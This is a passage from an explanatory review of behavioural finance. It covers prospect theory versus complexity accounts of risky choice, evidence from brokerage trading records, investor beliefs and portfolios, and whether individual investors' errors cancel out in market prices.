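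In a separate *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that fairly random answers can produce the pattern, and says that the mirrors were meant to detect this behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about whether people in earlier experiments were equally careless, and the gap between 21% and 3% suggests that they weren't.

Experiments with simple choices between two options should help, but their results so far conflict. Data Colada reports a new experiment by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they chose lotteries, but not when they chose mirrors. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical.

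### Wakker's objection

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but disputes what Oprea infers from this. Kahneman and Tversky never presented prospect theory as rational or confined its principles to risk, and they based the value function partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same pattern in riskless tasks supports the theory, and that complexity helps explain the pattern but doesn't replace the theory.

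Some of this dispute is about words. Economists usually call any observed choice a preference, whereas Oprea reserves the term for what is really best for a person by that person's own standards. Oprea's replies also describe the experiment as evidence for one old reading of prospect theory, which is close to Wakker's position. For a forecast under unchanged conditions, Wakker's point is decisive, because a systematic mistake is as predictable as a taste. It doesn't help much when conditions are about to change, for example because the client is about to hire an adviser.

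### Putting a price on complexity

Complexity is of little use in a forecast until someone measures it. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, measures how far a gamble's outcomes lie, on average, from the single sure amount that best approximates it. By this measure, a 50:50 chance of winning or losing $100 is more complex than a gamble with a hundred possible payoffs between −50 cents and +50 cents. Counting the outcomes would rank them the other way round. A person who dislikes complexity then values a gamble at

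$$V = \text{expected utility} - \lambda \times \text{complexity}$$

where λ is the strength of her dislike.

This can explain the refusals in Rabin's theorem without curved utility. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her and λ is 0.05. A 50:50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 has an expected value of $5 and a complexity of 105, half the gap between the outcomes. The penalty is λ times the complexity, or $5.25, so she refuses. But she will accept a 50:50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain $1,110, whereas Rabin's expected-utility maximiser had to refuse any 50:50 bet with a $1,000 loss, however large the gain.

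Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, let the penalty depend only on the probabilities and on which outcomes are distinct, so every 50:50 bet carries the same penalty, whatever the prizes. If that penalty is equivalent to $6 for an investor, she refuses a 50:50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, which has an expected value of $5, but accepts the same bet at ten times the stakes, where the expected value is $50. Under Principi's formula with λ at 0.05, she refuses both. Offering a client the same bet at two sizes would therefore give a forecaster some evidence about which kind of penalty applies.

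Neither penalty explains everything that looks like loss aversion. In a study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, students were more cautious when a bet involved a loss than when an equivalent bet didn't. Both bets had the same odds and a €21 gap between outcomes, so a complexity penalty predicts equal caution. Explaining the extra caution about losses requires a reference point, although complexity could account for some of the remaining caution.

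People seem to pay for simplicity outside the laboratory. Dong and Mononen cite work by Goodman and Puri, who documented demand for simple two-outcome bets even when better alternatives cost less. But in pooled data, differences between people can look like effects of complexity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The 61% looks too low. Difficulty comparing chocolate with fruit could explain it, but a population in which some people always prefer fruit and others always prefer chocolate would produce the same figures, even if nobody found any choice difficult. Si didn't study gambles, but anyone who pools the choices of different investors faces the same problem.

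### Choices and stated values

Noise also affects how a forecaster should measure a client's attitude to risk. Experimenters have long found that people look more cautious when they choose between two options than when they state what each is worth. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise can produce this gap even when preferences are stable, so the gap doesn't prove, as some had concluded, that people have no stable preferences to measure. Someone who slightly prefers a sure $14 to a gamble might choose the $14 nine times in ten, yet value the gamble below $14 only six times in ten, because stating a value is a noisier task.

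Allowing for such noise makes 80% of 323 earlier experiments consistent with stable preferences, but those experiments are a weak test. In newer data that recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of tasks, under stricter assumptions about the noise. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. No simple correction converts one measure into the other, so an analyst who wants to predict a choice should measure choices.

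### Which choices would people revise?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their own decisions to obey. According to Dong and Mononen, 82% picked a rule that a part shared by two gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. Most people break a similar rule in Allais's problems, which suggests many would revise those choices if someone pointed out the conflict.

Caution about small gambles looks harder to dismiss as a mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran an experiment with 999 people who chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's expected value half the time and a dollar below it otherwise, so people who cared only about expected value would have taken it in 50% of cases. Bernheim and colleagues applied three tests for mistakes, with conflicting results:

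- **Understanding.** People who correctly filled in a table of the payoffs and probabilities took the sure sum 75% of the time, against 67% for those who made errors. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain the caution.
- **Confidence.** People took the sure sum in 78% of the choices they felt fairly confident about and in 43% of the others. If low confidence is a sign of error, the mistake is to be too bold.
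- **Riskless versions.** People favoured the option that looked safe 76% of the time with risk and 64% without it. By Oprea's kind of reasoning, the caution is largely a mistake.

Follow-up work weakened the last two tests. People often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly, even if they thought they had chosen well. When Bernheim and colleagues made it obvious that the riskless tasks had no risk, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, the caution mostly disappeared from the riskless tasks but remained in the risky ones. This is evidence that the caution is a preference, but it isn't proof, because the test of understanding missed about a quarter of the clear mistakes in the riskless tasks.

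### Inexperienced investors, professionals and people with advisers

Both views predict that inexperienced investors will depart from expected utility, but they differ on how well a forecast transfers from one setting to another. If the departures are preferences, a client's loss aversion in a questionnaire should reappear in her pension choices, but if they are shortcuts, the layout of the form matters a great deal. In Oprea's data, replacing the price list with another way of asking for values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Careless savers choosing a percentage of shares between 0 and 100 may also average about 50%, which would make the portfolio rule's 51% look accurate for an unrelated reason.

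If departures from expected utility are mistakes, professionals should make fewer of them. Oprea cites experiments in which caution about small stakes, probability weighting and the Allais paradox declined or disappeared with experience. Yet just over half of the money managers Tversky and Kahneman studied made the Allais choices. A career in fund management may not resemble practising one task repeatedly with quick feedback, so a job title is weak grounds for assuming that someone maximises expected utility.

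A client who genuinely dislikes losses will probably keep avoiding them when she has an adviser, perhaps through products that limit losses. If her caution is a mistake, the forecast depends on what the adviser does. Oprea notes that there is little evidence that showing people a gamble's expected value changes how they value it, so an adviser who only supplies the numbers may achieve little. Changing the task can do more. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen studied people who switched between two options when asked versions of the same question repeatedly. When one option was clearly better, the share who switched fell by over 20 percentage points, to about 40%, after these people had faced the questions separately instead of as a set of twenty. The share stayed there when they returned to the original format. In the study's other type of question, the share didn't change.

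## Checking the predictions against investors' trading records

Brokerage records remove some of the doubts about laboratory experiments, because the investors chose to trade and risked their own money. But a record shows only that someone sold a stock, not what she believed about it or whether she needed the cash, so most of the patterns in these records have more than one plausible explanation.

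### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell stocks that have risen since they bought them and keep stocks that have fallen. *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?* (Odean, 1998) found it in the records of 10,000 accounts at a large American discount broker.

Odean looked at days on which an investor sold something and compared each stock in the account with its average purchase price. Suppose she owns three winners and two losers, and sells one winner. That day adds one realised gain, two paper gains and two paper losses to the totals. Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, give the results for all accounts from 1987 to 1993:

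$$\text{share of gains realised} = \frac{\text{realised gains}}{\text{realised gains} + \text{paper gains}} = 0.148$$

$$\text{share of losses realised} = \frac{\text{realised losses}}{\text{realised losses} + \text{paper losses}} = 0.098$$

Investors were therefore about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. This difference is of limited help in forecasting a single sale. At these rates, an investor who owns one winner and one loser and sells only one of them will sell the winner about 62% of the time, assuming the two chances are independent.

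Several ordinary explanations fail to account for investors' tendency to sell winners and keep losers. The winners they sold returned 3.4 percentage points more over the next year than the losers they kept, so the sales can't be explained by investors knowing something bad about the winners. Taxes should encourage people to sell losers, since a realised loss reduces the tax bill, and in December investors did realise a larger share of their losses than of their gains. Someone rebalancing a portfolio would usually sell only part of a winning position, but the tendency remained strong when Odean counted only sales of entire positions.

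A digest from CFA Institute (1999) points out that investors might keep losing investments because they expect them to rebound. This explanation is harder to rule out, because investors may have held that belief even though later returns show it would have been wrong on average.

In *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) looked at how the chance of a sale changes with the size of the gain or loss. If people hate realising losses, that chance should jump as a stock goes from just below its purchase price to just above it. They found little sign of a jump. The chance of a sale followed a V shape, rising with the size of both gains and losses, and investors who had bought recently were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. People who change their minds about a stock after a large price move could produce this pattern.

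Predicting whether an investor will sell a stock requires knowing how the rest of the account is doing, as well as the gain or loss on that stock. In *Wide framing disposition effect*, Brettschneider, Burro and Henderson (2020) studied American trading records from 1991 to 1996 and found that the disposition effect nearly vanished among active traders when half the stocks in the account were in profit.

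### What prospect theory predicts about selling

In Barberis and Xiong's formal model, which uses Tversky and Kahneman's value function but leaves out probability weighting, prospect theory often predicts the opposite of the disposition effect. Informally, the theory seems to explain the effect easily, because people who are cautious about gains would sell a stock that has risen, and people who gamble on losses would keep one that has fallen.

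In their main example, an investor has $40, can borrow without interest and is considering a $40 stock. In each half of the year, the stock is equally likely to rise 25% or fall 15%, and she judges her profit or loss at the end of the year. Under prospect theory, her best plan is to buy 4 shares, then hold about 5 if the price has risen after the first half and about 3 if it has fallen.

In the first half-year, a rise puts her about $40 ahead, and a fall puts her about $24 behind. Her value function is nearly straight over gains, so once she is ahead she will take almost any favourable risk that won't turn her gain into a loss. With the price at $50, she can hold 5 shares and still be slightly ahead after a 15% fall. When she is behind, she holds enough shares to end up slightly ahead if the price recovers, which takes only 3 shares at a price of $34.

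Loss aversion causes the difference between the two positions. A loss-averse investor buys the stock only if the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so she has more to gamble with after a rise than she needs to win back after a fall. This point is missing from the informal argument because that argument starts with someone who already owns the stock.

Barberis and Xiong also simulated 10,000 such investors with four stocks each and applied Odean's measure to their trades. They varied the expected return and the number of trading dates in a year. In 22 of the 33 combinations in which investors bought any stock, they realised losses more readily than gains. The disposition effect appeared mainly when expected returns were low and investors could trade often. It also depends on the curvature of the value function. In the two-period example, the effect appears when the exponent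 is lowered from 0.88 to below 0.77.

Barberis and Xiong proposed instead that investors feel a gain or loss when they sell, not at the end of the year. Since each extra dollar of gain matters slightly less than the one before, two separate gains feel better than one combined gain, which gives investors a reason to sell some shares after a rise. In the two-period model, this assumption predicts the disposition effect at expected returns of 9% to 11% but the reverse at 12% and 13%. It is an improvement, but it doesn't fit well with the missing jump in Ben-David and Hirshleifer's data. Researchers have established the disposition effect much more firmly than any explanation of it.

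### Trading too much

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. If these rates compounded for six years, $10,000 would grow to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 in the busiest traders' accounts.

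Before costs, the households that traded most did about as well as those that traded little. The gap in their returns after costs came mostly from commissions and the difference between buying and selling prices, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same penalty for frequent trading to a client who now trades without commission.

The average household replaced 75% of its portfolio each year, which is hard to explain by a need for cash or by rebalancing. Barber and Odean blame overconfidence, because people who overrate their own judgement see too many reasons to trade. This is plausible, but people who trade for fun and knowingly pay for it would have much the same trading records. The 1.5-point gap between the average household's return and the market's is also an imperfect measure of the cost of trading, since these households favoured small, volatile and cheaply valued companies.

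### Households that own no shares

Under the portfolio rule, an investor should hold some shares whenever their risk premium is positive. Even with γ = 20, a 5% premium and 18% volatility, the optimal holding is 8% of the portfolio. Yet many households own no shares.

Loss aversion can explain this. In Barberis and Xiong's model, investors buy a stock only if its expected return is high enough, and the minimum depends on how often they can trade. For a stock with 30% volatility, they need an expected return of about 10% a year with two trading periods, but only about 3% with twelve.

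A small fixed cost can also explain why a household owns no shares. Under the portfolio rule, holding the best amount of shares instead of none is worth φ²/(2γσ²) of savings each year, or about 1.3% with the usual inputs and γ = 3. That is $64 a year for a household with $5,000 and $6,400 for one with $500,000. The trouble of opening an account could easily put off the first household but hardly the second. Owning no shares is therefore much better evidence of loss aversion, distrust or pessimism in a rich household than in a poor one.

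Owning no shares isn't reliable evidence that someone avoids risk. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study for India's market regulator, Patankar and Rath (2026) counted 12.3 million people who had traded futures or options on shares in the two years to March 2026. At the end of that period, 35% of them held no shares or share funds in their electronic accounts.

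### Long shots and options

Probability weighting should matter most for investments that usually lose money but occasionally pay a great deal. Under prospect theory's 1992 estimates, a person would pay up to about $1.56 for a 1% chance of $100, which is more than its expected value of $1, although the formula is only approximate at such small probabilities. She would pay no more than about $4.56 for a 5% chance, which is less than its expected value of $5, because she counts the price as a loss if she doesn't win. Prospect theory therefore predicts that investors will be drawn to very unlikely gains, but not to every unlikely gain.

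Options can provide such long shots. An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date, and its buyer loses the whole purchase price if the market doesn't move far enough. Patankar and Rath measured each trader's realised profit after costs, using records from 15 brokers that covered about 90% of India's individual derivatives traders. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% lost money, compared with 90.9% the year before. Their combined net loss was ₹917 billion, or about ₹117,000 each, and options accounted for 92% of it. Nearly 97% of traders mostly bought options, according to the regulator's press release, which TaxGuru (2026) reproduces.

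A high share of losers doesn't prove that people are making a mistake. In a fair lottery with a 5% chance of winning, 95% of tickets lose, but the buyers as a group break even. India's individual traders, by contrast, lost about ₹720 billion as a group before costs. The average winner made ₹122,000 over the year, which is far from a lottery-sized prize and less than the ₹147,000 that the average loser lost.

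Costs explain only part of this. Outlook Money reports that fees and taxes turned about 440,000 traders' profits into losses, so roughly 82% would have lost money even if trading had been free. Insurance can't be the main explanation. Some people buy options to insure shares they own, and may lose on the option while gaining on the shares, but traders with less than ₹100,000 in shares and share funds accounted for 70% of the losses over two years.

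In the United States, trading costs were a larger part of the total. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2022) identified small investors' option trades from the way brokers route them to dealers. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) summarises their results as losses of about $2.1 billion from November 2019 to June 2021, plus $6.4 billion in trading costs.

The most puzzling purchases involve binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price finishes above a certain level and nothing otherwise. Suppose one pays $100 if an index finishes above 5,000. A bull spread could also pay $100 above 5,000, plus part of that sum if the index finishes between 4,900 and 5,000. The spread never pays less than the binary option and sometimes pays more, so nobody should pay more for the binary option.

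Goodman and Puri (2025), in *Overvaluing simple bets*, found that investors often bought a binary option when a better spread was available for less. Varma explains in *The Simplicity Tax* that the data were a year of trades on Nadex, an American exchange for small investors. Investors did this in 15% of trades on the S&P index, 19% of those on gold and 25% of those on silver. Risk aversion, loss aversion and the 1992 form of probability weighting can't explain this, because none of them would make a person value the binary option above the spread.

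A dislike of complexity might explain it, depending on how we measure complexity. Puri's model subtracts a penalty for each additional possible outcome, which favours the binary option. Principi's measure depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and can favour the spread. Suppose the index has a 50% chance of finishing above 5,000 and a 10% chance of finishing where the spread pays $50. By Principi's measure, the binary option then has a complexity of 50 and the spread 45. The simplest rival explanation is that buyers never looked at the spreads.

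Small investors don't always prefer simple products. Naranjo, Nimalendran and Wu (2025), in *Betting on Elusive Returns*, found that small investors' trading in complex options surged when brokers stopped charging commissions. Still, simple bets are spreading. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that American regulators approved Nasdaq's new binary index options in April, and that its rival Cboe promotes its own binary options for investors "who prefer simplicity".

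### What investors believe and what they hold

Perhaps these forecasts fail because the forecaster doesn't know what the investor expects. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) could test this in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* because Vanguard surveyed its American clients and matched their answers to their accounts. The clients gave 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020, and the average respondent had $520,000 at the firm.

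Under the portfolio rule, with γ = 4 and 20% volatility, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share of savings in stocks by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. Among Vanguard's clients, each extra point was associated with a stock share only 0.7 percentage points higher.

An investor who expected a 10% return over the next year would therefore hold only about 8 percentage points more in stocks than one who expected to lose 1%, whereas the rule implies a gap of 69 points. A risk aversion (γ) of 36 would match the smaller gap, but an investor that cautious would hold about 5% in stocks, and the average respondent held 67.5%.

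Survey answers are noisy, which makes any link look weaker than it is. Giglio and colleagues asked about expected returns in two ways, once as a single number and once as probabilities for five ranges, and used both answers to reduce this problem. The corrected response was 1.2 points, still far below 6.25. They then used the same correction to compare different kinds of investor:

| Investors | Extra points in stocks per extra point of expected return |
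|---|---|
| All, after correction | 1.2 |
| Replace less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.7 |
| Replace more than 4% a month | 1.8 |
| Have little confidence in their forecast | 0.8 |
| Are extremely confident in it | 1.4 |
| Trade often, log in often, are extremely confident and have a tax-advantaged account | 3.6 |

The last group comes closest to the investor in the model, and a γ of about 7 would explain its response. The estimated response is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 6.2. The result suggests that the rule describes a few attentive people fairly well and most others badly. An earlier survey found that clients' holdings at Vanguard were a good guide to their overall holdings, which counts against the possibility that optimists take their risks in accounts elsewhere.

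The differences between investors are a forecaster's main problem. One client in ten held less than 31% in stocks, and another held practically everything in them. An increase of one standard deviation in expected returns went with an increase of only 0.16 standard deviations in stock holdings, so beliefs accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in holdings. Even a forecaster who knew every client's survey answers would have predicted most of their portfolios badly.

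### What a forecaster can predict about one investor

Inertia is the easiest investor behavior to predict. Giglio and colleagues cite a study of Vanguard savers whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension plan. After 12 months, 89% still had all their money in the default investment. At another large American firm, only 29.5% of typical retirement investors made an active trade in a year.

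The best forecast of a household's holdings next year is therefore usually its holdings this year, adjusted for price changes. If a household has half its savings in stocks and half in bonds, and stocks return 20% while bonds return 4%, it will end the year with about 54% in stocks without trading. The forecaster can calculate this from an account statement without estimating γ.

A forecaster can also predict the direction of some errors. An investor who sells is more likely to sell a winning investment than a losing one, and one who trades often and pays trading costs will probably earn less than the market. An Indian who trades options will probably lose money. The trader's own record adds little to this last forecast, because about 90% of traders who had lost money two years running and kept trading lost again, which is close to the rate for all traders. Many people share these tendencies,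 but the effect on prices depends on how much small investors trade in the same direction at the same time.

Among investors who trade, beliefs also help to predict whether they buy or sell stocks. Vanguard clients who traded between two surveys were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have increased their stock holdings for each extra percentage point of return they had expected at the first survey. Optimists tend to remain optimists, because lasting differences between people account for 40% to 60% of the variation in beliefs.

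Timing is much harder to predict. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in clients' beliefs barely predicted when the clients would trade. The only useful predictor was the time between surveys, because people have more chances to trade in six months than in two. When share prices crashed in March 2020, clients' average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. Under the portfolio rule, clients would have moved about 25% of their savings out of stocks, but they changed their portfolios only slightly.

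The size of a trade is hard to predict even when the forecaster knows that an investor will trade. Among clients who traded, their beliefs, existing holdings and personal characteristics such as age and wealth together explained only about 15% of the variation in how much they changed the share of their savings in stocks.

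## Working out whether individual errors cancel in the market price

A forecaster who can't predict what one Vanguard client will hold may still predict a share price, because the price depends only on what all investors together want to hold. If one household holds too many shares and another too few, their errors may cancel and leave total demand unchanged. Whether this happens depends on what kinds of errors investors make and how much money is behind each error.

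### The cancellation argument

Yan (2006), in *Is Noise Trading Cancelled Out by Aggregation?*, sets out the usual argument before attacking it. Suppose an investor who makes no errors would demand an amount *D* of a stock. Investor *i* instead demands

$$D_i = D + \varepsilon_i$$

where ε*ᵢ* is her error. If the errors are independent and average zero, the total demand of *N* investors is very close to *N* × *D* when *N* is large. The price is then very close to what it would be if nobody made errors.

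We can put a number on "very close" using the market described earlier, where γ = 3, volatility is 18% and investors want to hold 60% of their wealth in shares at a premium of 5.8%. If investors on average want to hold one percentage point too little, the premium has to rise by γσ², or about 0.1 points, before they will hold all the shares. In the earlier example of 10,000 households, independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 points left the average off by only about 0.3 points. That moves the premium by about 0.03 points, too little for any forecaster to notice. But if every investor wants to hold 5 points too little, the premium rises by about half a point, to 6.3%.

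For individual errors to cancel, the money must also be spread fairly evenly among investors. Suppose one fund manages as much money as the 10,000 households combined, and its error also has a standard deviation of 30 points. The households' errors nearly cancel, but the fund accounts for half of total demand, so the average error is typically 15 points and the premium moves by about 1.5 points. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many independent decisions determine where most of the money goes, which may be far fewer than the number of investors.

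### When demand responds along a curve

Yan's first objection is that equal and opposite errors may not have equal and opposite effects on demand. Investors in Yan's examples follow the portfolio rule with γ = 1, written in log returns:

$$\text{share of wealth in stocks} = \frac{\text{expected log return} - \text{safe return}}{\text{volatility}^2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Stocks make up all the wealth in this market, so investors must on average hold 100% of their wealth in stocks. If volatility is 25% and nobody makes errors, the premium has to be 0.25², or 6.25%.

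Errors about the expected return cancel. An investor who overestimates it by 5 percentage points wants an extra 0.05/0.0625, or 80% of her wealth, in stocks, and one who underestimates it by the same amount wants that much less. Their average holding is still 100% of wealth, so the price doesn't change.

Now suppose investors know the expected log return but misjudge volatility, with beliefs spread evenly from 5% to 45%. These errors also average zero, but the formula for demand divides by volatility squared, so underestimating volatility raises demand much more than overestimating it lowers demand.

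| Believed volatility | Wanted in stocks at a 6.25% premium | Wanted in stocks at a 4.25% premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,300% of wealth | 500% |
| 15% | 189% | 100% |
| 25% (correct) | 100% | 68% |
| 35% | 76% | 59% |
| 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Average over all beliefs | 189% | 100% |

At the old premium, investors want nearly twice as many shares as exist. The price rises, and the expected return falls, until the premium is 4.25%. In general, if beliefs extend φ above and below the true volatility σ, Yan shows that

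$$\text{premium} = \sigma^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^2$$

The result doesn't depend on the investor at the top of the table, who wants to borrow twelve times her wealth, more than any broker would lend her. If nobody can hold more than 200% of their wealth in stocks, the premium still falls to about 4.7%. The result depends much more on how far apart the beliefs are. If they range only from 20% to 30%, the premium falls from 6.25% to about 6.1%, because the effect grows with the square of the spread. The result also depends on which average return investors know. If they know the average simple return instead of the average log return, the same spread of beliefs from 5% to 45% cuts the premium to 2.25%.

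Investors' beliefs about a broad share index seem unlikely to be as scattered as those Yan considers. Yan notes Robert Merton's point that frequent price data let investors estimate volatility accurately when it changes slowly, and suggests that the effect matters more in new industries, where there is little data. A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore the effect for the S&P 500 but should worry about it for a young technology sector.

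Errors about returns stop cancelling if investors can't sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). In the market above, someone who underestimates the return by 10 points wants to hold −60% of her wealth in stocks. If she can't sell short, she holds none. Someone who overestimates it by 10 points still wants 260%, so their average demand is 130%, which pushes the price too high. Edward Miller made this argument in 1977, and it applies to most households, which rarely sell short.

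The same person may also misjudge both returns and risk. An enthusiast for a stock probably expects high returns and little risk, while a pessimist expects low returns and a lot of risk. In Yan's example, errors about returns reach 5 points in either direction and beliefs about volatility again run from 5% to 45%. If the investors who are most optimistic about returns also see the least risk, the premium is only 1.1%. If they see the most risk, it is 7.4%, which is higher than if nobody made errors. A forecaster who knows only that investors misjudge risk therefore can't tell whether prices will be too high or too low.

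### When some errors carry more money than others

Errors that cancel today may not cancel after prices move. Suppose Anna and Ben each have $100 and invest in the same market. Anna overestimates the return by 5 points and holds 180% of her wealth in stocks, while Ben underestimates it by 5 points and holds 20%. Their errors cancel at first. If stocks then rise 30% and we ignore interest, Anna has $154 and Ben has $106. Anna now has 59% of the money, so the average error, weighted by wealth, is an overestimate of 0.9 points. If both keep their beliefs, the premium falls from 6.25% to about 5.3%.

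If stocks fall 30% instead, Anna has $46 and Ben has $94. The money-weighted error becomes an underestimate of 1.7 points, and the premium rises to about 8%. The effect is larger after a fall because Anna borrowed to invest and lost more than half her money. In both cases, the shift in wealth pushes prices further in the direction they have already moved, which makes low returns more likely after a rise and high returns more likely after a fall.

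Yan gives a more extreme case in which errors about returns are spread evenly between −20 and +20 percentage points. After a 30% rise, the expected log return for the next period is −0.4%, against 4.8% if nobody made errors. At 25% volatility, the average simple return would still be about 2.8%, slightly above the 2% safe rate in the example.

This effect requires investors' errors to persist. If Anna is as likely to be a pessimist next year as an optimist, her extra money doesn't favour either error. Vanguard's clients do seem to meet this condition, since the optimists among them tended to remain optimists, but they barely acted on their beliefs. If Anna and Ben responded as weakly as those clients, by 1.2 points in stocks for each point of expected return, Anna would hold 106% and Ben 94%, and after a 30% rise Anna would have just 50.7% of the money. The effect probably matters much more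 among investors who borrow heavily than among ordinary savers. (What happens to wealth over decades is a separate question.)

Some errors have more money behind them from the start, because people choose whether to take part and how much to stake. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) studied this with betting markets, auctions and committees in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*. The tasks, 15 in the 2022 working paper, were classic ones in which people tend to make a particular mistake. In some tasks, people who got the answer right were more confident and took part more strongly, which greatly reduced the error in the group's result. In others, confidence had little to do with being right, or the people who were wrong were more confident, and the error persisted or grew.

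Suppose 60 people in a betting market believe a wrong answer and 40 believe the right one. If those who are right stake $20 each and the others stake $10, 57% of the money is on the right answer. If the stakes are reversed, only 25% is. So a forecaster who expects investors with bad judgment to stay out of a market needs some evidence that they know their judgment is bad. The busiest traders in American brokerage accounts earned the least after costs, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

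### When investors make the same error

Errors most often fail to cancel because many investors make the same one, which is a simpler reason than either of Yan's. If 1,000 small investors each tossed a coin every month to decide whether to buy or sell a stock, their decisions would be independent. Between 47% and 53% of them would be buyers in 19 months out of 20, and one month's figure would not help predict the next month's.

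Barber, Odean and Zhu (2009), in *Systematic noise*, found that small investors' trades were highly correlated with one another. The pattern also persisted, and if small investors were net buyers of a stock one month, they were likely to be net buyers the next. The study used the records of 66,465 households at a discount broker, which Barber and Odean had already used to study excessive trading, and 665,533 investors at a large retail broker. Together the records cover 1991 to 1999.

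Several of the patterns are familiar from individual accounts. Small investors bought stocks that had recently done well, avoided selling stocks at a loss, and were net buyers of stocks with unusually high trading volume. In the 2006 version of *Systematic Noise*, Barber and colleagues also report that purchases were concentrated in fewer stocks than sales were. This makes sense if attention drives purchases, because an investor can buy any stock in the news but can usually sell only what she already owns.

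The disposition effect can lead many investors to make the same error at once. If one investor sells a winner because she dislikes selling losers, her sale barely affects the price. But when a stock has risen for a year, most of its owners have a gain, so they all have the same reason to sell.

People who learn the same true fact will trade together, so correlated trading doesn't prove correlated error. Barber and colleagues ruled out taxes, changes in risk aversion and passive reactions to the trades of large institutions as the main causes, and concluded that psychological biases "likely contribute". Feng and Seasholes (2004) reached a different conclusion in *Correlated Trading and Location*, using Chinese brokerage accounts that showed where each investor was when trading. Investors who lived near a company's headquarters reacted alike to its public announcements, and their trades fitted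 a model of rational investors with different information. Both explanations could be right, but the American patterns, such as buying stocks with high trading volume, are harder to attribute to information, because high volume isn't in itself a reason to buy.

These records also don't show how much prices moved. Every purchase needs a seller, so small investors can be net buyers of a stock only if someone else, usually an institution, is a net seller. If institutions will sell large amounts at close to fundamental value, small investors' shared error has little effect on the price. Whether they will depends on the limits of arbitrage. But the correlation does show that a forecaster can't assume small investors' errors have cancelled before arbitrage begins.

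### When it pays to follow others

Rational investors don't always push a price back towards its correct level. In a 2005 article, the economists Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran argued that a few rational people can be enough to produce a rational result when people gain by doing the opposite of what others do. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*. When people gain by doing the same as others, their actions are *strategic complements*, and a few irrational people can have a large effect.

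An example with firms' prices shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the right price for every firm has just fallen from $100 to $50, but one firm in ten irrationally keeps charging $100. The other firms are rational and know this.

- **Complements.** Each rational firm does best by charging $5 plus 90% of the average price, so it wants to stay near the others. The rational firms then charge about $74, and the average price is about $76.
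- **Substitutes.** Each rational firm does best by charging $95 minus 90% of the average price, so it wants to move away from the others. The rational firms then charge about $47.50, and the average price is about $53.

If all firms were rational, the price would be $50 in both cases. With complements, one irrational firm in ten keeps the average price more than halfway from $50 to the old price, because every rational firm responds to the irrational firms and then to the other rational firms' responses. With substitutes, the rational firms undo nearly half of the error.

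In an experiment published in 2001, Fehr and Tyran tested whether individual errors cancel in the market price. They studied money illusion, which means judging by amounts of money instead of what the money will buy. Participants acted as firms and set prices. The experimenters then announced a cut in the amount of money in the economy. If everyone lowered their prices in proportion, nobody would be better or worse off in real terms. When the experimenters showed payoffs in real terms, prices adjusted quickly. When they showed payoffs in money terms, and participants had to correct for the price level themselves, prices took much longer to fall and participants lost earnings in the meantime.

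Participants made much smaller errors when they faced computers they knew would respond rationally. Most of the delay in cutting prices therefore came from people expecting others to be slow, which gave them a good reason to be slow too. Prices also adjusted much faster after the amount of money increased. This fits money illusion, because people attracted by high payoffs in money terms are reluctant to cut prices but not to raise them.

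In a later experiment, published in 2008, Fehr and Tyran compared complements and substitutes. When actions were substitutes, participants earned more by doing the opposite of others. They looked ahead when forming expectations, and prices adjusted very quickly. When actions were complements, participants earned more by following others. Their expectations stayed close to past prices, and prices adjusted slowly. This is good evidence for the rule, but the participants were setting product prices in small groups, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a share market.

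Share trading can involve either kind of incentive. An investor who buys a share for its future payments should buy less as others push up the price, because she gets the same payments for more money. For an investor who plans to sell next month, buying an overpriced share can be sensible if she expects others to pay even more then. A forecast that relies on rational traders to correct the price is therefore safer for an asset that soon pays a known sum, such as a one-year government bond, than for a share that people buy mainly to resell.

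Following the price can also turn traders' independent errors into a shared one. *Adaptive Expectations, Confirmatory Bias, and Informational Efficiency* (Aldashev, Carletti and Righi, 2010) models traders whose initial opinions about a new asset vary but are right on average. Suppose the asset's fundamental value is 0.50 but it goes on sale at 0.70. If all the traders treat the latest price as better information than their own opinions and adopt it as their estimate, nobody sees a reason to trade and the price stays at 0.70 permanently, even though their initial opinions averaged 0.50.

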